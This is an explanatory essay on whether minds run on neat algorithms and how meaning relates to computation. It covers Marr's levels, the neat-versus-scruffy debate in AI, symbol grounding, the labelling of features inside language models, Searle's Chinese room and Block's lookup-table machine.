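# Must thinking run on neat algorithms? How the meaning of a mental process relates to the code or tissue that carries it out

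## Algorithms, levels of description, and neat versus messy designs

Many cognitive scientists and philosophers hold that thinking is a kind of computation, in which a brain gets from what it perceives to what it does by working through procedures, much as a computer works through a program. This raises two linked questions. The first is whether the procedures are orderly, with a few separable parts and clean internal records, or too tangled for anyone to summarise. The second is how a procedure relates to the physical material that carries it out. Transistors switch and neurons fire according to physics and chemistry, and it is not obvious what makes a given pattern of switching or firing an addition, or a thought about rain.

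### One function, two algorithms

A mathematical function pairs inputs with outputs. Multiplication, for example, pairs 6 and 8 with 48, but the function doesn't specify how to calculate 48. An algorithm is a finite procedure that turns inputs into outputs by definite steps. Different algorithms can compute the same function.

One way to multiply 6 by 8 is to start with 8 and keep adding 8 until there are six of them: 8, 16, 24, 32, 40, 48. Another is to halve the 6 again and again, dropping remainders, while doubling the 8. This gives 6 and 8, then 3 and 16, then 1 and 32. Adding up the doubled numbers that stand beside an odd number gives 16 + 32 = 48. (It works because 6 is 2 + 4, so six eights are two eights plus four eights.)

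Someone who saw only a calculator's answers could not tell which algorithm it was using. Timing it would help, because multiplying 600 by 8 takes 599 additions by repeated addition but nine doublings and three additions by the halving method. Looking inside would also help, because the running total passes through 24 and 40 only under repeated addition.

Either algorithm can run on pencil and paper, on gear wheels or on transistors. Implementation is the relation between an abstract algorithm and a physical system that carries it out. Although examples are easy to give, the relation is hard to define, and much of the philosophical dispute is about its definition.

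### Marr's three levels

David Marr, who studied vision at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), gave these distinctions their best-known form. In *Vision*, Marr (1982) used a supermarket cash register as an example and argued that understanding it requires explanations at three levels.

The top level, which Marr called the computational theory, is what the cash register does and why. It adds, because addition fits what shoppers expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing. The order of the goods should not affect the total, nor should splitting them into two piles and paying for each separately. Buying an item and returning it should cost nothing overall. Together these conditions define addition, so one can work out what the register has to compute without opening it.

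The middle level covers how the device encodes numbers and which algorithm it applies to them. Thirty-seven is 37 in Arabic numerals, 100101 in binary and XXXVII in Roman numerals. Each notation makes some information easy to see and the rest harder to see. Decimal notation shows at a glance whether a number is a power of ten, while binary shows whether it is a power of two. The choice of algorithm depends on the notation. Adding the rightmost digits first and carrying works well with Arabic numerals but not at all with Roman ones.

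The bottom level is the hardware. A child who adds from right to left and carries may be following the same algorithm as the register's transistors. Marr also mentions an unbeatable tic-tac-toe machine that W. D. Hillis and B. Silverman built from Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set.

The levels constrain one another only loosely, though hardware does favour some algorithms. Nerve fibres grow easily in three dimensions, so a brain has vastly more connections than cells, and parallel algorithms suit it better than they suit a conventional computer. There need not be three levels. An earlier working paper, *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (Marr, 1976), had four, with a separate one for mechanisms such as adders and memories. Marr called the top level the most important and the most neglected, because he thought the problem shapes a computation more than the hardware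 does. Giving the top level priority is useful only where a compact theory exists at that level.

### Minds as programs

The computational theory of mind is the view that mental processes are computations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* defines it in a strong form, as the view that the mind is literally a digital computer and thought a kind of computation. This is a much stronger claim than that computers can model minds, since meteorologists model storms on computers without supposing that storms compute. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, Searle repeats the common slogan that the mind is to the brain as a program is to hardware, and then questions it.

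Functionalism is a different claim, though the same people often hold both. It is the view that a mental state is what it is because of its causal role, whatever it is made of. For a functionalist, pain is the state that injury typically causes and that leads to wincing and efforts to make it stop. Similarly, anything that lets blood through one way and stops it from flowing back is a heart valve, whether it is made of tissue or plastic. A valve has a causal role but computes nothing, so functionalism does not by itself imply the computational theory.

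Someone who accepts both views holds that the causal roles that matter for thinking are roles in a computation. One program can run on different materials, so on this combined view a mind could too. The program doesn't have to be tidy and could consist of a hundred thousand special cases.

### Neats and scruffies

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) argued through the 1970s about how tidy their designs should be. Roger Schank, who built programs to process stories and other ordinary language, called his own work "scruffy" and the logic-based work of people such as John McCarthy "neat". The psychologist Robert Abelson used the terms in print in *Constraint, Construal, and Cognitive Science* (1981), crediting them to an "easily guessable colleague". Wardrip-Fruin (2008), in *EP 4.4*, a history of early AI programs, identifies the colleague as Schank, who had moved from Stanford to join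 Abelson at Yale.

McCarthy, at Stanford, wanted to reduce intelligence to axioms stated in mathematical logic. Schank and Abelson relied on large amounts of hand-coded knowledge and on scripts, which are stored sequences of familiar events such as a visit to a restaurant. In the newsgroup discussion *who first used "scruffy" and "neat"?*, Engelson, Hirst and colleagues (1996) traded memories of the period. One contributor, the philosopher and AI researcher Aaron Sloman, remembered the main contrast as between Stanford, with its theorem provers and general-purpose planners, and MIT, where Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert led a group that thought clean general methods could not work. Sloman counted Marr as one exception, an unsuccessful neat at MIT.

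Poirier (2025), in *Neat Versus Scruffy*, argues that researchers used the labels partly to claim authority for certain kinds of design and to mark out the boundaries of the field. The labels also have a fairly definite meaning as descriptions of mechanisms. A neat mechanism has few, reusable, separable parts, each with a stable job, while a messy one has many overlapping, special-purpose or entangled parts, with no short description of how they work together.

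Abelson intended one of his early programs as a general model of political ideology, with neutral procedures and data that supplied a particular set of beliefs. The data in the demonstration came from the American right of the Cold War, and some people called the program the "Goldwater machine" after the Republican senator Barry Goldwater. But as Wardrip-Fruin points out, the procedures were ideological too. They divided the world into good and bad actors, and they dismissed any statement from a disliked source, even one that the program's own data supported. Swapping the data therefore could not have turned the program into a model of Goldwater's liberal contemporary Adlai Stevenson.

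Abelson defended scruffiness with a story from anthropology. In the 1950s anthropologists found that they could describe the kinship terms of many societies exactly by combining a handful of features such as sex and generation. They hoped to treat the rest of culture and language the same way, but apart from pronouns, hardly anything else was as orderly. Abelson argued that people who start from a formalism end up studying whatever it fits.

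The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum fairly objected that Schank had not shown the scheme to be more than a set of rules of thumb that happened to work on certain examples. Abelson partly conceded the point. Scripts did obey strict constraints, for example that people do not step from an aeroplane into a swimming pool, but some of the Yale programs left these constraints unstated. A programmer could have entered a restaurant script in which the customer eats the bill and hands the food to the cashier, and the software would have accepted it.

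By the end of the 1980s, connectionists had joined the argument. They built networks of simple units and stored knowledge in the strengths of the connections. In *Logical vs. Analogical or Symbolic vs. Connectionist or Neat vs. Scruffy* (1990, reprinted in *AI Magazine* in 1991), Minsky criticised both connectionists and logicians for trying to explain intelligence as physics explains matter, from as few assumptions as possible. He thought biology was the better guide, because a brain's abilities come from thousands of specialised subsystems that evolved over hundreds of millions of years.

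Some of the evidence came from programs that consist of if-then rules. When such a program fails, the programmer adds a rule. This works on small problems, but as the rules pile up, each new one becomes more likely to interact with the others in ways nobody foresaw. Minsky proposed combining methods, surrounding every neat scheme with scruffier machinery to connect its knowledge with the uses of that knowledge. The argument rests on engineering experience and on how brains happened to evolve, so it makes mess likely in a working mind but doesn't show that mess is necessary.

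Sloman has a more principled reason for expecting mess. An intelligent system has to act quickly, so it stores the results of past reasoning for reuse. When one of its beliefs proves false, the conclusions it drew from that belief are scattered through its memory, and finding them all would take too long. It can only correct them one at a time, as they cause trouble, and the clutter grows with age. If this argument works, it shows that the contents of such a memory will be messy, though the machinery that stores and retrieves them could still be neat.

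### Problems without a compact theory

Marr (1977), in *Artificial Intelligence*, had already framed the dispute better by asking about problems instead of researchers' tastes. He said that a problem has a Type 1 theory when one can state what a solution must compute, and why, separately from any algorithm for computing it. The Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its component frequencies, is a clear case because the mathematics is the same whether a digital computer works through the steps or laser optics perform it all at once.

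Other problems may be solvable only by a large number of processes acting together, "whose interaction is its own simplest description". Marr called such an account a Type 2 theory, and the leading candidate was protein folding. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Many forces act on the chain as it moves about in fluid. Only a few of them matter at any moment, but those few are decisive, and they change from one moment to the next. A simplified theory has to leave some forces out, and it will fail if most of them are crucial at some stage. The most promising work in 1977 simulated the whole process, including the random jostling, until the chain settled. Neural networks now predict protein structures from amino acid sequences, which did not require first finding a compact theory of folding.

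Marr thought some problems fall between the two kinds. Physics can often be divided into independent parts, as when electrical forces act independently of gravity, but sometimes it can't, and there is a range of cases in between. Finding a compact theory proves that one exists, but failing to find one leaves the question open. A large, clumsy program that works may even hide the theory, because the key idea can be buried under all the small decisions made in writing the program.

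In Marr's own field, vision, Béla Julesz had proposed that people can tell two textures apart only if they differ in simple statistics: how common each brightness is, or how the brightnesses of pairs of points go together. The theory was clean and fitted much of the data. But Julesz also found textures that differ in the statistics of pairs and still look the same, so something further decides which differences people can see. Marr replaced the theory with a collection of grouping processes that have arbitrary-looking preferences, for instance for vertical and horizontal arrangements. Marr concluded that a theory can predict performance very well and still be wrong about what produces it, and suspected that English grammar might be another such case, with the linguists' abstract rules only approximating a set of processes that are "all the theory that there is".

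### Neat is not the same as interpretable

A mechanism is interpretable when people can find and state how it works. Neat mechanisms are often interpretable, but a mechanism can have one property without the other. Suppose that four people, A to D, vote on a motion that passes if at least two approve. In plain logic, the rule is "A and B, or A and C, or A and D, or B and C, or B and D, or C and D". Minsky used formulas like this to show how a notation can hide a simple pattern. A reader soon sees the rule with four voters, but with forty the formula has 780 pairs, even though the rule is just as short. The Goldwater machine is the opposite case, because its design is messy but anyone with the code could read it.

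Sloman remarked that neural networks are designed with neat mathematics, but their behaviour on hard problems is scruffy and difficult to understand. Minsky called this the "Problem of Opacity", because a network's knowledge is stored in numerical coefficients that nothing outside the network can access. He suspected that brains have the same problem and work around it by using some parts to model roughly what other parts do. He also expected uniform networks to stop improving beyond a certain size unless something led them to form compact, localised concepts. Networks have since grown enormously and kept improving, so either Minsky was wrong about the limit or training produces something like those concepts. Finding out which requires looking inside the networks.

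Four questions keep these issues apart. They apply equally to a computer program, a trained network and a crab's nerve cells.

1. Does a neat description fit the system?
2. Did the task require a neat mechanism?
3. Can people find the description?
4. Does the description settle what the system's states mean?

To fit a system, a description must match its intermediate steps as well as its answers. If repeated addition is the correct description of a calculator, then something in the calculator has to pass through 24 and 40 on the way to 48. Yet a good fit does not show that the task required that mechanism. A child who has memorised the times tables gets 48 just by recalling it. No table would be big enough for ten-digit numbers, so there the task does push towards a general method. Whether people can find a description that fits depends on them and their tools as well as on the system, so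 a failed search is weak evidence that the system is messy.

Philosophers distinguish syntax, the form of symbols and the rules for handling them, from semantics, what the symbols mean. They commonly hold that an internal state represents something if it carries information about that thing, the system uses it for that information, and it can be wrong. A cash register would work the same way if its numbers stood for sheep passing through a gate. Even a complete description of its algorithm would not specify what it is adding up. The shopkeeper settles that by using it for prices. Nobody uses a brain in that way, so if its states mean anything, the meaning has to come from somewhere else. Searle's best-known argument is that it cannot come from running a program.

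## A program whose symbols have English names

Four years before Searle published that argument, the computer scientist Drew McDermott (1976) made a simpler point in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*. He complained about programmers who gave the main loop of a program a name such as UNDERSTAND. If the programmer renames the loop G0034 throughout, the program runs exactly as before, so the original name is not evidence that the program understands anything. McDermott called such names "wishful mnemonics" and thought they were most likely to fool the programmer.

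The same goes for a program's data. Many programs of the period stored knowledge in a semantic network, a set of named points joined by named links. Such a network might record that HAPPINESS is a STATE-OF-MIND, with nothing inside HAPPINESS except its name. McDermott's test was to replace key names with meaningless computer-generated ones and see whether the programmer still admired the system. The statement that HAPPINESS is a G1073 is much less impressive. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Truly Part of You* goes further and replaces every suggestive name, so that nobody could tell from the network alone whether it was about happiness or hamburgers.

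The test removes one bad reason for believing that a program understands, but it doesn't show that the program lacks understanding. A program that understood English would still understand it whatever its symbols were called, just as people understand English though their nerve cells have no labels. Without the names, the case for understanding has to rest on what the system does with its tokens and how they connect to things outside it.

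### The solar system and the atom

The test is most instructive on a program that does something worthwhile, such as working out analogies. *The Structure-Mapping Engine* (Falkenhainer, Forbus and Gentner, 1989) describes a program that does this, usually known as SME. It implements the psychologist Dedre Gentner's theory that an analogy carries over a system of relations between things and ignores what the things themselves are like. In Ernest Rutherford's model of the atom, for example, electrons circle the nucleus as planets circle the sun. The analogy works even though the sun is hot and yellow and the nucleus isn't.

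SME takes two descriptions as input, which in this case people typed in. The programmers gave some statements short names to reuse them inside longer ones. With each short name replaced by its full statement, the descriptions of the solar system and the hydrogen atom total ten statements, built from fourteen different words. The relation comes first, so `(attracts sun planet)` means that the sun attracts the planet. The last column replaces each word with an arbitrary token.

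| Description | As written | Renamed |
|---|---|---|
| Solar system | `(greater (mass sun) (mass planet))` | `(G8 (G5 G1) (G5 G2))` |
| | `(greater (temperature sun) (temperature planet))` | `(G8 (G6 G1) (G6 G2))` |
| | `(attracts sun planet)` | `(G9 G1 G2)` |
| | `(revolve-around planet sun)` | `(G10 G2 G1)` |
| | `(cause (and (greater (mass sun) (mass planet)) (attracts sun planet)) (revolve-around planet sun))` | `(G12 (G11 (G8 (G5 G1) (G5 G2)) (G9 G1 G2)) (G10 G2 G1))` |
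| | `(cause (gravity (mass sun) (mass planet)) (attracts sun planet))` | `(G12 (G13 (G5 G1) (G5 G2)) (G9 G1 G2))` |
| Atom | `(greater (mass nucleus) (mass electron))` | `(G8 (G5 G3) (G5 G4))` |
| | `(attracts nucleus electron)` | `(G9 G3 G4)` |
| | `(revolve-around electron nucleus)` | `(G10 G4 G3)` |
| | `(cause (opposite-sign (charge nucleus) (charge electron)) (attracts nucleus electron))` | `(G12 (G14 (G7 G3) (G7 G4)) (G9 G3 G4))` |

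SME begins by pairing statements that have the same relation word, such as the two that begin with `attracts`. It then pairs the items in the same position in those statements, here the sun with the nucleus and the planet with the electron. Words for quantities, such as `mass` and `temperature`, can pair with each other when the statements around them match. Next, SME combines the pairs into the largest sets it can in which nothing has two partners and the parts of paired statements are also paired. It scores each set, giving more weight to pairs that belong to a larger matching structure. It also copies any connected statement that the atom's description lacks from the solar system's description.

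For this input SME produced three sets of matches. The best scored 6.03. It paired the sun with the nucleus, the planet with the electron, and the solar system's difference in mass with the atom's. The second set paired the objects in the same way but matched the solar system's difference in temperature with the atom's difference in mass. It scored 4.04, mainly because nothing else in the description depends on temperature. The third set, which scored 1.87, matched the sun's mass with the electron's. From the best set SME inferred that the electron revolves around the nucleus because the nucleus is heavier and attracts it.

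On the renamed input, SME would return the same three sets with the same scores, provided that someone told it which tokens stand for relations and which for quantities. The inference would now read `(G12 (G11 (G8 (G5 G3) (G5 G4)) (G9 G3 G4)) (G10 G4 G3))`. SME checks whether two words are the same, not what they mean. Falkenhainer and colleagues gave it no other knowledge of stars or atoms, or even of the logical rules for `and`. SME can still find a pattern that two sets of statements share, prefer the deeper of several matches and fill in a gap, but the reader supplied everything about heat, weight and electric charge.

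The renaming has to be consistent across the two descriptions, which shows how much the choice of words contributed. Gravity pulls on a planet and an electrical force pulls on an electron, but the programmers wrote `attracts` for both, so they had already decided that these were the same relation. If they had written `pulls-electrically` for the atom, SME would have found no match for that relation. The atom's description also already states that the electron revolves around the nucleus, so SME added only the reason it does so.

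### The dispute over hand-coding

Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992) made this objection part of a wider attack in *High-Level Perception, Representation, and Analogy*. They argued that a central part of thinking is turning a mass of raw information into a description that has the relevant facts in usable form, and that programs such as SME start after people have done that part. Anyone who writes a description for SME has to make many somewhat arbitrary choices, and the result is sensitive to each of them. Their other main target was BACON, a program that rediscovered scientific laws, including one of Kepler's, from numerical data. BACON was given only the relevant kinds of data, which Kepler had to pick out from many.

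One of SME's own test cases supports them. Falkenhainer and colleagues tested SME on stories that psychologists had also given to people. In one story, a hunter whose arrows have no feathers shoots at a hawk called Karla and misses. Karla offers the hunter some of her feathers, and the hunter promises never to shoot at a hawk again. In the matching story, a country called Gagrach fires missiles at its neighbour Zerdia and misses. Zerdia offers to sell Gagrach some computers, and Gagrach promises not to attack again.

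The text of the second story says only that the missiles were badly aimed. In the description that SME received, the attack failed because the missiles did not use the supercomputers, which matches the hunter's lack of feathers. Likewise, the hunter gets the feathers as a gift while Gagrach buys its computers, yet both descriptions use the relation `obtain`. A sensible reader might well make the same additions, but that reader would have already seen much of the parallel before SME starts.

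Forbus, Gentner and colleagues (1998), in *Analogy just looks like high level perception*, replied that each description is meant to capture how a person might construe a situation on a particular occasion, so it must be selective. The descriptions also contain irrelevant and misleading facts, such as the temperatures in the solar system example. SME ranks analogies in the same order as people do.

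They added that other programs had written some of the descriptions. Their best example is PHINEAS, which Falkenhainer built with SME as one component. In one run, it received a description of how temperatures change when someone puts a hot brick into cold water. It had no theory of heat. It searched its stored examples, found one in which liquid flows until two pressures are equal, and used SME to match temperature with pressure. From this it proposed a new physical process, worked out that immersion could act as the connecting pipe, and ran a simulation to check whether the new theory explained the observation. The program labeled the process PROCESS-1, which the researchers call "heat flow".

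The name PROCESS-1 is as uninformative as G0034, and the achievement doesn't depend on the name, so this part of PHINEAS does well on McDermott's test. It is good evidence that a general matching program can help build new descriptions. But PHINEAS worked with concepts that people had chosen for it, such as temperature, pressure and contact.

Chalmers and colleagues also made the stronger claim that perceiving a situation cannot be separated from the rest of thinking even in principle, because what is relevant in the situation depends on what one compares it with. Douglas Medin and colleagues demonstrated this dependence in 1993. People said an ambiguous figure had three prongs when they compared it with a three-pronged figure, and four when they compared it with a four-pronged one. Forbus and colleagues accept the dependence but see no need for a single inseparable process. A first comparison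 could suggest what to look for, a second look could revise the description, and the cycle could repeat. Processes that depend on each other can also be usefully studied separately, as physiologists do with breathing and circulation.

The critics preferred Copycat, a program by Melanie Mitchell and Douglas Hofstadter. It solves puzzles such as "If abc changes to abd, what does aabbcc change to?" Copycat builds up its own description of the letters by identifying groups and sequences. But its designers decided in advance which concepts could stand in for which others and how readily, and Forbus and colleagues fairly complained that this was hand-coding too.

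In *Structure-Mapping vs. High-level Perception*, Morrison and Dietrich (1995) thought that the two camps were explaining different aspects of analogy, which seems right. SME models one step well enough that it is still in use nearly forty years later, often inside larger simulations, according to *The Structure-Mapping Engine* (Gentner and Forbus, 2025). Neither program explains how its symbols come to be about anything, because people chose what each symbol stands for.

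### Roles and causes

Philosophers have two main ideas about what could give a token its meaning without anyone assigning it. One is the token's role among other tokens. On this view, `cause` means cause because of the inferences it takes part in, and `sun` means the sun because of everything else the system has stored about it. SME's tokens have very small roles, but a larger system could connect millions of statements. (Searle would reject this idea however large the system, since he holds that syntax never suffices for meaning.)

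The main difficulty is that the same pattern of roles can fit different subjects, a fact SME itself relies on. The renamed solar system also describes a firm and its employee if G5 is wealth, G6 age, G9 paying, G10 working for someone, and G13 a gap between two amounts. The firm is then richer and older than the employee. It pays the employee because of the gap in wealth, and the employee works for it because it is richer and pays them. Further statements would rule out this reading, but others might remain. The mathematician Max Newman made the general point in 1928 that if any relation at all will do, one can find a given pattern in any collection with the right number of members.

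The other idea is that a token means whatever it is causally linked to in the world. Stevan Harnad, in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), compared a system of pure symbols to someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese. The learner goes from one string of unknown characters to the next and never reaches a meaning. Harnad proposed that a system first learn to sort what its sensors pick up into categories, such as horses and striped things, and use the names of those categories as its basic symbols. It could then define new symbols by combining old ones. Someone who had never seen a zebra could recognise one from the description "a horse with stripes".

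Explaining meaning by causes raises a different problem, because any token has too many of them. Suppose a token usually appears when a horse is in front of the camera, but also when a cow is there in the dark. If the token means whatever causes it, it means "horse, or cow in the dark", and it was right both times. But it must be possible for a representation to be wrong. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem. A common response is to count only the causes that the token evolved or was trained to respond to. This helps, but a network trained only on daylight pictures never learned whether to include or exclude cows in the dark.

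### Putting English names on a language model's features

Large language models raise the same problem in reverse, because their internal states start without English names and researchers add them afterwards. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, define a feature as any interpretable property that a network's neurons encode. Formally, a feature is a direction in the space of the network's activations, which are the numbers its neurons produce for a given input. Single neurons often make poor features because many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore often train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the activations as a combination of a few items from a very long list. Each item is a candidate feature, identified at first only by a number.

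In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic made lists of this kind for the model Claude 3 Sonnet. The longest had about 34 million entries. Entry 31,164,353 responded to mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers held its activity at ten times the usual maximum, the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

Nobody can label millions of features by hand, so another language model does it. It reads passages in which the feature was strongly active, with the activations marked, and writes a short description. Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced this method in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), along with a way to test the descriptions. A model is given only the description and predicts how active the neuron will be at each word of a text. The description is then scored by how well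 the predictions match the real activations. They labelled all 307,200 neurons of the older GPT-2 XL, and only slightly more than a thousand descriptions scored 0.8 or higher, where 1 is perfect. Later researchers often use a test that takes less compute, in which a model reads the description and picks out the passages that activate the feature.

In 2023, Jing Huang and colleagues re-examined the best-scoring OpenAI labels and found high error rates even among those. Labels can be wrong about when a feature is active. In *A is for Absorption* (2024), David Chanin and colleagues describe a feature that appeared to mark words beginning with S but did not activate on "short", because a separate feature for that word activated instead.

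Other labels correctly describe what activates a feature but are wrong about what it does. Yoav Gur-Arieh and colleagues found in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) that labels written from strongly activating passages often missed the feature's effect on the model's output. Labels based on the words the feature makes more likely captured that effect better, and combining both kinds of evidence worked best. The two kinds correspond roughly to the two accounts of meaning, since the passages show what causes the feature to activate and the words show part of its role.

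Thomas Heap and colleagues applied the same automatic labelling procedure to networks with random weights, which had learned nothing (*Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, 2025). The labels scored about as well as those for trained networks. Even a random network receives a different set of numbers for each word, so a feature that responds to a single word is easy to label correctly. A good score is therefore no evidence that the feature plays a part in anything the network has learned. Showing that takes an experiment on the feature itself, as with the bridge. The most informative experiments replace part of a network's activity with what it would have been on another input.

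### From labels to beliefs

Even perfect labels would leave out much of a thought's content. If the features for "dog", "man" and "biting" are all active, we still don't know whether the dog bit the man or the man bit the dog, or whether the model believes it happened or is making up a story. David Chalmers, one of the three critics of SME, addresses this gap in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) by proposing that researchers try to identify propositional attitudes, such as believing that it is raining, wanting to win a game, or thinking rain 70% likely. The ambitious version, which he calls thought logging, would keep a running record of all the relevant attitudes in a system.

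Chalmers finds that current methods each supply only part of this. A probe is a simple classifier trained to detect something in a network's activations, such as whether the network treats a statement as true. It can handle whole propositions, but researchers have to choose them in advance, so it will miss a goal that nobody thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder doesn't need propositions chosen in advance, but it mostly yields concepts rather than propositions. A model's written reasoning contains whole sentences, but they may not match the process that produces its answer.

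A thought log would need a way to find out how active concepts combine, and a way to tell a belief from a goal or a supposition, presumably by what each leads the system to do. It would also need what philosophers call a psychosemantics, a theory of what makes a physical state a belief with one content and not another. Some of these theories base content on causes. On others, a system has whatever beliefs and desires make the best sense of its behaviour as a whole. The choice of theory could change what goes in the log. Suppose a chatbot has a state that becomes active when a user describes rain and leads it to recommend an umbrella. On a causal theory, the state might be about the user's words, because they set it off, while on a theory based on making sense of the advice, it would be about the weather.

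## The Chinese room and what its rule book might contain

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, imagines himself in the position of a program whose symbols have lost their English names. He knows no Chinese and sits in a locked room with batches of Chinese characters and a rule book in English. He uses the rules to identify characters purely by shape and to choose which ones to hand out in response to those that come in. To the people outside, the incoming characters are questions and the outgoing ones are answers as good as any native speaker's. Searle follows the rules perfectly without knowing what any of the characters mean.

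### The argument and its target

Searle aimed the Chinese room at the programs that Roger Schank's group had written at Yale. Such a program could take in a story about a man who orders a hamburger, finds it burned and storms out without paying. If asked whether the man ate the hamburger, it would answer no. The story doesn't say so, but the program has a script for what usually happens in restaurants. In the room, one batch of Chinese characters is the script, another is the story and another is the questions, while the rule book is the program. Searle also imagines answering questions about stories in English. To people outside the room, his answers in both languages look equally good, but he understands only the English ones.

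A person can stand in for the computer because a program consists of steps that anyone can follow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* traces the idea to Alan Turing, who in 1948 described a chess program that someone could carry out on paper without knowing how to play chess.

Searle argues against strong AI, the view that a computer with the right program literally understands, and that the program explains how people understand. He has no objection to weak AI, the use of programs as tools for stating and testing theories about the mind. He doesn't attribute strong AI to Schank. Schank did say that one of his programs understood stories, but he meant that it could build a chain of causes representing what happened in them. Searle uses "understand" in the ordinary sense, in which he understands English well, German badly and Chinese not at all.

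Ten years later, Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, set the argument out in numbered steps:

1. Programs are formal. They specify what to do with symbols by their form alone.
2. Minds have contents. Thoughts are about things.
3. Syntax is not the same thing as semantics, and it is not enough to produce semantics.
4. Therefore running a program is not enough to produce a mind.

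The room is meant to support step 3. It also yields a shorter argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out. If strong AI is true, some program makes whatever runs it understand Chinese. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese, so strong AI is false. The two versions have different weak points, and most well-known replies attack one or the other.

Searle denies only that a system could think just by running a program. Neither version concludes that machines can't think, and Searle says that people are machines and that they think. He adds the premise that brains cause minds, and infers that anything else that causes a mind must have causal powers at least equal to a brain's. He leaves open whether silicon chips could have such powers.

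### A book of scripts

None of Schank's programs could have fooled a Chinese speaker for long, so Searle supposes that the programmers keep improving the rules until nobody can tell the room's answers from a native speaker's. Such a rule book would be far beyond anything that existed in 1980. David Cole, a philosopher who has criticised the argument since 1984, points out that the book would need a whole life story for the person who seems to be answering, because people outside might ask "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?"

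Several philosophers who reject Searle's general conclusion agree with him about scripts. Andy Clark thought that a computer running Schank's program knew nothing about restaurants because it lacked the flexible internal structure that brains have and artificial neural networks might have. On this view, the rule book is poor, and a better one might produce understanding. Schank himself later became a sceptic, writing in 2015 that no computer can understand what people tell it.

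Searle thinks a better rule book would make no difference. He intends his argument to hold for "whatever purely formal principles you put into the computer", since a person could also follow them without understanding anything. Considering rule books that work in very different ways helps test this claim.

### A table of every conversation

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block described a machine that only looks things up. He was arguing against the view that intelligence consists in passing a test like Turing's, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Block first revised the view so that it didn't depend on gullible judges or lucky guesses. In the revised version, a system is intelligent if it has the capacity to reply sensibly to any series of remarks. (By intelligence, Block means the ability to think at all,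 not cleverness.) Block's machine, as he describes it, meets this definition but does not think.

The number of different series of sentences that someone could type in an hour is finite, because English has a finite number of words. A team of programmers goes through them all and keeps each series that reads as a conversation in which the second speaker always replies sensibly. To give the replies a consistent personality, the programmers might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. The machine stores these conversations. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types out the next line. When the judge answers, the machine finds the conversations that begin with the three sentences so far, picks one and types out the fourth.

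The psychologist George Miller and colleagues estimated that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of twenty words. Block arbitrarily supposes that 10¹⁵ of these make sense and that an hour's conversation contains a hundred of them. The programmers would then have to sort through (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ series of sentences, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block also describes a smaller version that stores only one reply to each remark. Only the judge's fifty sentences can then vary, but that still leaves about 10⁷⁵⁰ conversations.

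Block concludes that this machine has "the intelligence of a toaster". If he is right, whether a system is intelligent depends partly on how it produces its replies, and not only on its behaviour, even counting everything it would have said in reply to other remarks. Block compares the machine to someone who plays two chess grandmasters at once, as Black against one and White against the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other board. The games may be brilliant, but they are no evidence that the person copying the moves can play chess.

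One objection is that the machine is physically impossible. Block replies that he is refuting a claim about what intelligence is, and that a machine we can coherently describe is enough for that. This is a good defence, but it limits what the example shows. No real machine could hold the table, so a real machine that talks sensibly for an hour must reuse the same parts in different conversations, although those parts could still be badly tangled. Behaviour therefore remains good evidence about what is going on inside, even if it isn't what intelligence consists in.

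The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested amending the definition to require that an intelligent system reply sensibly without the explosive growth that makes the table so large. Block points out that this is a condition on how the system works inside, and he had set out to show that intelligence requires such a condition.

Block also objects that the table's apparent intelligence really belongs to the people who made it. If it makes a pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. Block doesn't think this rules out intelligent machines altogether, even though people design every computer program. If engineers gave a machine general methods for learning and solving problems, the results would be its own, just as people's intelligence is their own even though their parents did a great deal to produce it.

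In a footnote, Block imagines that the table arose by cosmic accident. Nobody would have written its jokes, yet it would be just as unintelligent, because it would still only be matching and retrieving. So the table is unintelligent because its processing is crude, though its makers' contribution explains why it seems intelligent.

Some philosophers would reject this verdict. Michael Pelczar's *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition* argues that an artifact could have a conscious, intelligent mind if its input-output architecture were comparable to a human brain's, whatever internal structure supported it. Block admits that he can't say exactly what the table lacks, beyond a certain "richness" of processing. That is a gap in his account, though we can know that a paper clip isn't alive without a theory of life.

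The table is also hard to classify as neat or messy. Its search procedure is very simple, but nearly everything the machine can do depends on entries that are each useful in only one conversation.

### A simulated brain

Researchers at Berkeley and MIT suggested to Searle that the rule book might instead describe the brain of a Chinese speaker, neuron by neuron, and tell him how to work out which neurons fire next. They argued that if the program does just what a Chinese speaker's brain does, one can't deny that it understands Chinese without also denying that Chinese speakers do.

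Searle finds this an odd suggestion from supporters of strong AI, who were supposed to believe that one can explain the mind without studying the brain. He then changes the room so that the man operates a system of water pipes, in which each connection corresponds to a synapse, a junction between neurons. The book tells him which valves to open and close, and Chinese answers come out. Searle finds it obvious that neither the man nor the plumbing understands Chinese. He argues that the pipes reproduce the pattern in which neurons set one another off but not the brain's power to cause understanding, just as a computer simulation of a rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet.

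The comparison with rain doesn't hold for every simulation, because an artificial heart does pump blood. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Chalmers's principle is that a simulation of something is the real thing when being that thing depends only on how the parts are organised. Being wet clearly depends on more than that, but Searle and his critics disagree about whether understanding does.

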